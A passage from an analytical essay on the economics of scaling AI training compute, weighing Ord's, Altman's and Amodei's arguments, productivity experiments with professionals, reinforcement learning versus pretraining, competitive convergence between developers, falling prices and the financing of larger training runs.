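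In the earlier illustration with error rates, the length of task a model can finish is inversely proportional to its reducible loss. If that is roughly true, 6.5 is a more useful figure than 20.

Even a power of 6.5 is steep, so Ord's claim that lowering the loss is very expensive still holds under the new measure. His comparison with tractable problems is weaker. Computer scientists relate the computation a problem requires to something they can count, such as the number of stops on a delivery route, and the power would change if they counted something else. Loss has no equally natural link to the amount of useful work a model does. A decision about spending depends on value, and the choice between Ord's accuracy and any other index doesn't affect that decision, because θ stays the same.

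### Altman's case for exponential investment

Sam Altman of OpenAI argued the opposite case in his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, though he began from almost the same technical premise as Ord. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and the compute used to produce answers.

His second observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His third was that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

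Decent evidence supports the first observation. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience. The scores of frontier models rose roughly linearly over time. Compute grew by a roughly constant factor each year, so scores that rose with the logarithm of compute would follow that pattern. But algorithms and post-training also improved during those years, and test scores have a ceiling, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of training compute.

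The second observation also has support from an estimate, cited by Lu, that the cost of matching GPT-3.5's score on a standard exam fell more than 280-fold in two years, or about 17-fold a year. In the spending model, cheaper use raises V for any given C because serving costs less and more people become customers.

The conclusion depends on the third observation, for which Altman gave no measurements. If intelligence is I = a ln C and value grew exponentially with intelligence, as e^(bI), value would equal C^(ab). This is the power law above, with θ = ab. Since θ might be 0.1 or 2, exponential growth in value with intelligence does not guarantee increasing returns.

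Faster-than-exponential growth means that θ rises as models get better. If value grows faster than every exponential, θ must eventually pass 1, and from then on each extra dollar earns more than the last. That point could be far off. Suppose θ is 0.3 at 10^26 FLOP. If it rises by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 1 at 10^33 FLOP, far beyond any run that a company could now pay for. If it rises by 0.4, it passes 1 before 10^28 FLOP. Altman's claim could be true in either case, but it would have much bearing on near-term investment only in the second.

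Altman's claim is also about value to society. A developer that captured only a constant share of that value would face the same θ but should spend less. At θ = 0.5, for example, a developer that captured half the value should spend only a quarter of what it would if it captured all of it.

Ord and Altman hardly disagree about the technology, because a logarithm and a power of 0.050 look nearly the same over the range that developers have explored. But Altman is confident about how steeply value rises, while Ord leaves that question open.

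A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a discussion of Ord's essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked Ord about OpenAI's apparent argument that costs rise exponentially but value does too, so "the economics check out". The commenter noted that a naive calculation does not support this. If people earn a constant hourly wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, so a model that can do it cannot justify more than twice the cost.

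That calculation gives a low θ in the formula. If ten times the compute makes tasks 1.43 times longer, as in the illustration with error rates, and value is proportional to length, then θ is 0.154. Returns would increase only if value grew faster than the 6.5th power of task length. The commenter thought the fixed wage an implausible simplification, and it does leave out the work of dividing a long project into short tasks, checking them and joining them together. A model that can do the whole project saves that work too, but the saving would have to be worth an enormous amount to bring θ up to 1.

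### Experiments with translators

The most direct evidence on how value changes with capability comes from experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text unaided and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. They received $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each translation that three experienced translators gave an average grade of at least 6 out of 7.

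Translators took an average of 601 seconds per text without AI and 414 seconds with a model. For translators with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute reduced the time by 12.3 percent, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute by $0.19, or 16.1 percent. The gains went mainly to slower translators, whose time fell by 21.1 percent per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 percent for faster ones.

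A 16.1 percent gain corresponds to a θ of about 0.06. But earnings include what translators would have earned without AI, and a customer would pay only for the improvement. The average model saved 187 seconds per text, and a model with ten times the compute would save about 238, or 27 percent more, which gives a θ of about 0.10.

A power law and a logarithm imply different spending rules, but the experiment's data fit both. The models spanned just over two factors of ten in compute. Starting from the average of $1.18 per minute, two tenfold increases would raise earnings to $1.56 under a logarithm, with each adding $0.19, and to $1.59 under a power law, with each adding 16.1 percent. That three-cent difference was undetectable because the standard error on a single tenfold increase was almost $0.08.

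### The experiment with 13 models and 500 professionals

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The 13 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included analyzing an A/B test, evaluating a vendor contract and turning a plan into a chart. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert graded it at 5 or more out of 7.

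A tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with about 6 percent less time per task, half the effect for translators. The slope (−0.0608, standard error 0.0593) was not statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one at least that large about 31 percent of the time. Data analysts and managers worked faster with larger models and consultants worked more slowly, but none of those slopes was significant either.

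The table converts the results of both experiments into θ. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the standard errors. The range for time saved assumes that the average saving of 187 seconds is exact.

| Experiment | Quantity | Change for ten times the compute | Implied θ | Range for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | Earnings per minute | +16% | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Translators | Time saved by AI | +27% | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
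| Professionals | Tasks per hour | +6% | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 |

For a person doing a short task with a chatbot, these results rule out anything near increasing returns. They do not give the θ for a developer's whole business. A developer also gains when a better model attracts new customers or does work that no earlier model could do. Merali's comparison leaves out these gains because it kept the users and tasks fixed, and every participant could finish the half-hour tasks unaided. If most of the extra value comes from new kinds of work, the true θ could be many times larger.

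The results on quality support the same conclusion. Merali also had experts grade answers that the models produced alone, on the tasks that needed no outside tools. Ten times the compute raised those grades by 0.51 points out of 7, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. But people who used a model scored about 4.3 regardless of its size, so they improved on the weaker models' answers and made the stronger models' answers worse.

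Merali says in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a summary on LessWrong, that the experiment was not designed to explain this. Participants may have failed to recognize good work or stopped once the result seemed good enough for the bonus. Either way, a customer who accepted the best models' answers unchanged would gain more from scale than the participants did.

The models also had no tools and could not run code, so the experiment is weak evidence about the agents that companies now sell. AI raised total earnings by $0.34 per minute on tasks that called for tools, compared with $1.58 on other tasks. Merali cites the lack of tools as a likely reason the experiment understates what AI can do.

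### Where the headline figures mislead

Merali's result for yearly progress is clearer than the one for compute. Each year of progress reduced task time by 8 percent, and the abstract attributes 56 percent of that gain to compute and 44 percent to better algorithms. The yearly figure is statistically significant, but the margin of error on the split is so wide that compute could account for none of the gain or for more than all of it. The yearly estimate also includes participants without AI, whom Merali treated as if they had a model from November 2022, while the compute estimate leaves them out.

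Merali also reports that access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent. That percentage is relative to an adjusted baseline of $0.69. Relative to $0.98, the plain average for people without AI, the gain is 50 percent. Average time per task fell by only about 100 seconds out of 1,600, which was not significant. Earnings per minute can rise by a much larger percentage than time falls because the fastest workers count heavily in the average. Cutting a task from 10 minutes to 5 adds $1.50 per minute, but cutting one from 40 to 20 adds less than $0.40.

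Merali uses the 81 percent gain to forecast the effect of AI on the whole US economy. The forecast uses a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate was about half a percent over a decade. Merali multiplies the share of work that AI can affect (19.9 percent) by the average productivity gain on that work (175 percent) and by labor's share of costs (57 percent), which gives about 20 percent. The 175 percent figure is based on the assumption that the 81 percent gain compounds as task times fall 8 percent a year for five years. Starting from 50 percent instead would lower the forecast to about 14 percent. Both forecasts are far above Acemoglu's. Neither gives a value of θ for training compute, because the yearly trend combines the effect of compute with the effects of everything else that improved.

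In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated the use of current models on all the tasks of all US occupations and estimated that workers in 47 percent of occupations could save substantial time on at least half of their tasks. Apart from the limits of chatbots themselves, the main obstacles to further savings were privacy and companies' proprietary systems, which a larger model would not remove. Their result helps estimate the size of V, but estimating θ would require repeating the simulation for models with different amounts of training compute. Merali plans to come closer to this with a standing panel of professionals who will do the same tasks each time a major model comes out.

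### Why a small exponent can justify a large run

A developer may have reason to continue even when θ is low, because θ sets the share of value worth spending, and the value may be very large. Worldwide pay for labor is about $50 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. If a model created value equal to 1 percent of that, or $500 billion, and θ were only 0.06, as for the translators' earnings, ten times the training compute would add 15 percent, or $74 billion. Moving from a $700 million training run to a $7 billion one would then return to society almost twelve times the added cost.

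A developer that collected $20 billion of that value after serving costs would gain only $3 billion from the same 15 percent increase, less than half of the extra $6.3 billion it had spent. To break even, it would need a θ of about 0.12. A tenfold increase can therefore be worth much more to the world than it costs and still lose money for the company that pays for it.

Epoch AI's economic model GATE covers the whole economy, and its results are far more extreme. Its estimate of the best level of investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have committed to their Stargate data centers. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* adds that investment in compute might exceed 10 percent of world output, most of it before AI had produced much value. These figures depend on the assumption that AI can eventually take over most human work. Epoch AI says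 that the $25 trillion "raises several puzzles".

### What companies' revenues and plans imply

OpenAI's figures seem at first to support a much higher exponent than Merali's. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), compares the company's computing capacity with its annualized revenue.

| Year | Computing capacity (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue ($ billion) |
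|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2025 | About 1.9 | More than 20 |

Capacity grew 9.5-fold and revenue 10-fold, which would give a θ of about 1.02. But the table cannot show what a larger training run is worth, because its capacity figures include the chips that serve customers. Twice as many customers need roughly twice as many chips even if the model never improves. Companies also build capacity because they expect demand, so revenue can drive compute and vice versa. Friar believes that more compute would have brought faster growth, which could well be true for a company short of chips.

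Amodei's remarks on the podcast suggest a value between Friar's and Merali's. He described a simplified company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving customers who pay it $150 billion. He said that raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion would make the model only 1.4 times larger, and that each extra dollar would be worth much less because returns are logarithmic. He concluded that a company should spend a substantial fraction of its business, "not 5%, not 95%", on training.

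If value grew only with the logarithm of compute, it would make sense to spend a fixed sum on training instead of a fraction of income. Spending a fraction makes sense if ability is logarithmic in compute and value is exponential in ability, because value is then a power law in compute. The company in Amodei's example has $100 billion left after serving costs and spends half of it on training. If that is the best choice, the exponent θ is 0.5, and spending the extra $20 billion would bring in about $18 billion. Amodei stressed that his numbers were only illustrative. They are based on what he considers a plausible business, not on measurements.

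His second example is closer to the case of a tenfold increase. A model costs $1 billion to train, earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion. The company also spends $10 billion on its successor, so it loses money overall even though each model makes money. To recover the extra $9 billion, the successor would have to bring in $12 billion after serving costs instead of $3 billion, which requires a θ of at least 0.6. A developer cannot infer from the first model's profit that θ is this high, because a good average return on past training is weak evidence about the return on the next, much larger sum.

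Even past returns are hard to establish. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI earned a decent margin on running its models in the GPT-5 period, but had little or nothing left after paying for staff and marketing, even before research and development. Anthropic has since done better, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had also committed to about $800 billion of compute for training and serving together, which it could pay for only with much higher future revenue.

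The simple rule fits such commitments poorly because it assumes that a developer knows V before it buys the compute, and developers order data centers a year or more ahead. If demand is higher than expected, they miss out on some profit, but if it arrives late, they may go bankrupt first. Amodei gave this risk as his reason for not buying far more compute, even though he expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030: "if you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves".

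## Other uses of the money and the effect on competition

A developer that decides against a tenfold larger pretraining run can spend the money on reinforcement learning, longer answers or research into better methods. These alternatives help explain why developers gave pretraining less priority in 2024 and 2025 and more again in 2026. They also affect how much a company gains from having more compute than its rivals.

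### Where the next dollar should go

Suppose a developer divides a fixed budget among these four activities, spending x₁ on pretraining, x₂ on reinforcement learning, x₃ on longer answers and x₄ on research. If the last dollar of reinforcement learning adds more value than the last dollar of pretraining, moving a dollar from one to the other raises the total at no cost. No such move can help once

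∂V/∂x₁ = ∂V/∂x₂ = ∂V/∂x₃ = ∂V/∂x₄

where V is the value of the model. Only the last dollar matters. Pretraining may account for most of what a model can do and still be a poor place for the next dollar.

If each tenfold increase in spending on an activity adds a fixed amount a to V, the last dollar adds an amount proportional to a / x, where x is the spending on that activity. Spending on each activity should therefore be proportional to its a. Suppose a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. A developer that spends 1 percent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining would gain 33 times as much from an extra dollar of reinforcement learning as from an extra dollar of pretraining. It should shift money to reinforcement learning until it spends a third as much on that as on pretraining, then increase both in that ratio.

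Research makes every dollar of training go further, so its value grows with the training budget. A method that doubles efficiency is worth $1 billion to a developer with a $1 billion run, but only $100 million to one with a $100 million run. If a tenfold increase in research spending doubled efficiency, the same calculation would put research spending at about 30 percent of the training budget. The benefits also carry over to later models, which justifies spending more, but rivals may also get them, which is a reason to spend less.

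### How reinforcement learning and longer answers scale

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared these returns using two charts from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. Both charts show o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. One plots it against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for answering. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both appear to span a factor of about 100. Over that range, more compute for answering raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent.

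Reinforcement learning has half the slope, so it needs twice as many factors of ten in compute for the same gain. Raising the score from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. A later OpenAI chart is roughly consistent with this, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then asked how much more compute a model would have to use when answering to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he estimates took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He used earlier estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer.

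| Gain in ability | Pretraining compute | Compute for answers | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | – | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT-level jump | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The second row implies that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, the same ratio as in the earlier example.

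Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first because developers had spent so little on it. Raising it from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent increases total training compute by only 9 percent. By Ord's estimate, that tenfold increase brings the same gain as making answers three times as long. For a developer that spends $1 billion on pretraining and $2 billion a year on serving, the extra reinforcement learning would cost $90 million once, while the longer answers would add $4 billion a year. Customers who pay by the token would cover part of that, but many would use the model less.

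Pretraining already cost a lot, so another tenfold increase was expensive, whereas developers could scale up reinforcement learning many times over with a small increase in total spending. This difference explains the move to post-training in 2024 and 2025 without assuming that the pretraining scaling law had failed.

Scaling up reinforcement learning is cheap only while it uses much less compute than pretraining. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point by July 2025. In October 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about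 a million, so he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended.

### Objections to Ord's numbers

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but questions the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on a few points read off charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small expense. In another group's experiments, which used much less compute, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable tests.

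Doubling the slope of the reinforcement learning scaling curve would reduce the increase in compute needed for a GPT-level jump from a million-fold to a thousand-fold, and raise the best budget for reinforcement learning from one-third of the pretraining budget to two-thirds. Ord is probably right about the direction for the first reasoning models, but his numbers are a poor basis for forecasting later ones.

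Longer answers also cannot replace reinforcement learning for every task. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning enables some tasks that a model could not do before, however many tokens it used.

Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about whether longer answers will stay expensive. In *The Scaling Series*, Ord estimates that since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold in parameters and use about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. He suspects that the cost of running the best agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they complete. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability soon falls. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, at about a third of the cost. Both can be right, because matching last year's best performance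 can get cheaper even as the best available performance gets more expensive.

### Why pretraining regained weight in 2026

On Ord's estimates, a developer that spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining has already gone past the best split between the two, so the next dollar should go to pretraining. Several developments in 2026 fit this, including the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss. Anthropic also charged about five times as much for Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd takes this as a sign that the model was about five times larger, but price is weak evidence of size because it also reflects what customers will pay.

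Larger models also became easier to serve, which weakened one of the main reasons for keeping models small. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Overall progress did not slow as the cheap gains from reinforcement learning ran out. The highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026, slightly faster than the average of 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A shift back to pretraining could explain this, but so could reinforcement learning scaling better than Ord thought. The companies have not published the breakdown of training compute that would show which explanation is right.

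### A constant lead in compute

Suppose one company always has ten times as much training compute as another, and both use the same methods. Under the Chinchilla formula, reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is training compute, so the larger company's reducible loss is always 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, times the smaller company's. But the gap in nats, which is 30 percent of the smaller company's reducible loss, shrinks as both companies add compute.

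| Growth in both companies' compute | Smaller company's reducible loss (nats) | Larger company's reducible loss (nats) | Ratio | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 10 times | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 100 times | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 times | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The smaller company's delay does not change either. If effective compute grows eightfold a year at both companies, the smaller one reaches each loss about 13 months after the larger one, but the gap between their losses, in nats, keeps shrinking.

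### The convergence argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer whose lead in spending keeps growing will end up with little advantage. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that never raises its budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only the leader also increases its spending. The gap in loss after t years is

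A[(g_h g_a)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C₀]^(−α)

Here C₀ is the compute both developers start with, and g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for chips, algorithms and the leader's spending. Gundlach and colleagues set the growth factors at 1.4, 2.8 and about 3.6, and α at 0.155. The meek developer's effective compute then grows about fourfold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The table applies their constants to a starting budget of $1,000, which they say was enough for a leading model in 2017.

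| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's reducible loss (nats) | Leader's reducible loss (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | Almost 0 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader has little reducible loss left while the meek developer is still catching up. With the smaller exponent from 2020, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

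No company could spend $110 trillion on a model. If the leader's spending stopped growing, its compute would be a fixed multiple of the meek developer's, and its advantage would shrink as in the previous table.

Gundlach and colleagues add that the two models become harder to tell apart. An ideal observer who knows the probabilities that both models give to each token needs an average of about 2.65 / ΔL tokens to identify the better one with 95 percent confidence, where ΔL is the gap in nats. That is about 13 tokens at a gap of 0.20 and 265 at a gap of 0.01, so even at the smaller gap, such an observer needs less than a page of text on average.

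Measured as a ratio of the losses, however, the leader's advantage grows. The leader's reducible loss is about half the meek developer's at the peak and about a seventh after ten years. The argument therefore holds only if nats are the right measure of an advantage.

### When a small gap still matters

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, a group that includes all three people who made the original argument, worked out which measures converge. If a measure rises with compute but has an upper limit, the gap between two developers always disappears eventually, because both approach the same limit. Under a mild condition on how smoothly it grows, a measure without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Even the logarithm of compute grows too fast.

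They give the example of two software engineers. The first checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so her measure, the share of work that is correct, cannot exceed 100 percent. The second wants the AI to reliably finish the longest task possible, and task length has no obvious limit, so she will keep benefiting from the leader's compute long after the first engineer has stopped noticing it.

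The models of the two companies with a tenfold difference in compute also get closer in loss but further apart in task length, if error rates fall in proportion to reducible loss, as in the earlier illustration. Suppose the smaller company's model can finish 100 steps and the larger company's can finish 143. After both companies increase their compute a hundredfold, the gap in loss halves, but the models can finish 203 and 290 steps, so the gap in task length doubles from 43 steps to 87.

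Buyers may also pay to have a better model than their rivals. A hedge fund or a law firm in a dispute may want the better model however small the difference, and a contract that goes to the highest scorer can be won by any margin. Fogelson and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't cover such contests. Rank can matter even where cheap systems outperform people. In chess, any cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, but a stronger engine still beats a weaker one.

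Gundlach and colleagues assumed that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms, but leaders may also keep their best methods secret. In the extreme case where the meek developer gets only better chips, the same formula gives a gap that peaks at 0.55 nats after about six years and is still 0.49 after ten, compared with 0.09 after ten years under the original assumption. Fogelson and colleagues are right that some shared progress is enough for losses to converge eventually, but a delay of decades would be effectively permanent for most business purposes.

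Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let AI learn things that are not in human text. In their data, models at a fixed price per token were catching up with the best ones on a knowledge test, but models of a fixed size seemed to be holding steady or falling further behind.

The convergence argument is sound for loss and for tasks that a model can do nearly perfectly, but it is much weaker as a forecast of who will earn the most from AI.

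### What the models of 2024 to 2026 show

As a rough test, the next table uses Epoch AI's index to compare models from three developers with the best model available at the time. These developers are known for publishing their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models.

| Model | Release | Score | Points behind the best model | Months since a leading model first scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
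| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 140 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157 | 5 | 4 |

These four examples show no sign of convergence, though the scores are uncertain by two or three points and other choices of model would give different gaps. They also don't test the argument directly, because none of these developers kept its budget fixed. But they show that a lead of a few months has been hard to extend. The gaps of four to seven months are much shorter than the 13-month delay that a tenfold difference in compute would cause, so these developers either had more than a tenth of the leaders' compute or learned a lot from the leaders' methods and models.

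Competition between the leaders gives a stronger reason to doubt that compute decides everything. In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity was an advantage over Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. Yet Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, compared with a little over $40 billion for OpenAI in August (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). Anthropic evidently still thinks compute matters, because it agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

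### The falling price of a given performance

Even if leaders stay ahead, each lead loses value quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

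Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a newly reached score initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition and better technology remove it. A developer therefore has to recover much of the cost of a larger model within months, which makes a tenfold increase in size harder to justify than the model's lifetime usefulness would suggest.

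Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 posted prices and found that the price of a token, adjusted for model quality, fell only about twofold a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price of each token fell.

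Much of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. Roodman followed the cheapest model that could match an earlier score, while Zhu's index covered the whole market, including many models that were not the cheapest for their quality. Zhu also found that leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. Roodman's figure is good evidence that the best performance of past models becomes cheap, but it is a poor guide to how fast a typical customer's bill falls.

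Smaller developers do not necessarily benefit when older levels of performance become cheap. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading companies are cutting their own costs too, so open models are less of a threat than they seem. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, is OpenAI's own product. A leading company can sell both the best model and the cheapest version of last year's, but it earns little on the cheaper one if rivals can match it.

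### How long tenfold steps can be financed

So far, revenue has grown fast enough to support larger training budgets. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their annualized revenue in 2024, more than quadrupled it in 2025 and raised it from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Over the whole period, revenue grew slightly faster than training costs, which rose 3.5-fold a year.

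Training has taken a large share of that money. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, when its revenue was about $4.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute for all purposes, against revenue of $17 billion.

Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the loss largely to computing costs, which is hard to reconcile with a compute bill smaller than revenue. Either other charges caused most of the loss, or the loss and the compute bill are based on different definitions of computing costs. The loss alone is poor evidence that Anthropic cannot afford its next model.

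The table extends current trends from about 10^27 FLOP, roughly the estimated compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. As before, each tenfold increase in compute takes 17 months and multiplies the cost by six. The number of chips is for a 100-day run on Nvidia H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed. The last column uses the published Chinchilla formula.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Date on trend | Cost of the final run | H100-equivalent chips | Fall in loss from the last tenfold step (nats) |
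|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Late 2026 | $1.4 billion | 0.3 million | 0.032 |
| 10^28 | Spring 2028 | $8 billion | 3 million | 0.023 |
| 10^29 | Autumn 2029 | $50 billion | 29 million | 0.016 |
| 10^30 | Early 2031 | $300 billion | 290 million | 0.011 |

The step to 10^28 FLOP looks affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

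A training run of 10^29 FLOP would strain Anthropic's budget. According to Rubio-Licht, the company has committed to spend about $448 billion before the end of 2030, mostly on infrastructure, or roughly $110 billion a year. At $50 billion, the run would take almost half of a year's commitments, before any spending on serving customers, experiments or reinforcement learning.

The step to 10^30 would probably break the trend. One run would cost almost a third of the world's current spending on AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year. Chip supply is also growing too slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold. The largest run's share of new chips has to double every year to keep up, which cannot go on for long.

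All of this depends on revenue the companies have not yet earned. Anthropic says in its filing that much of its revenue is not under long-term contract. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). If that continued while revenue only doubled each year, compute spending would exceed revenue within about nine months.
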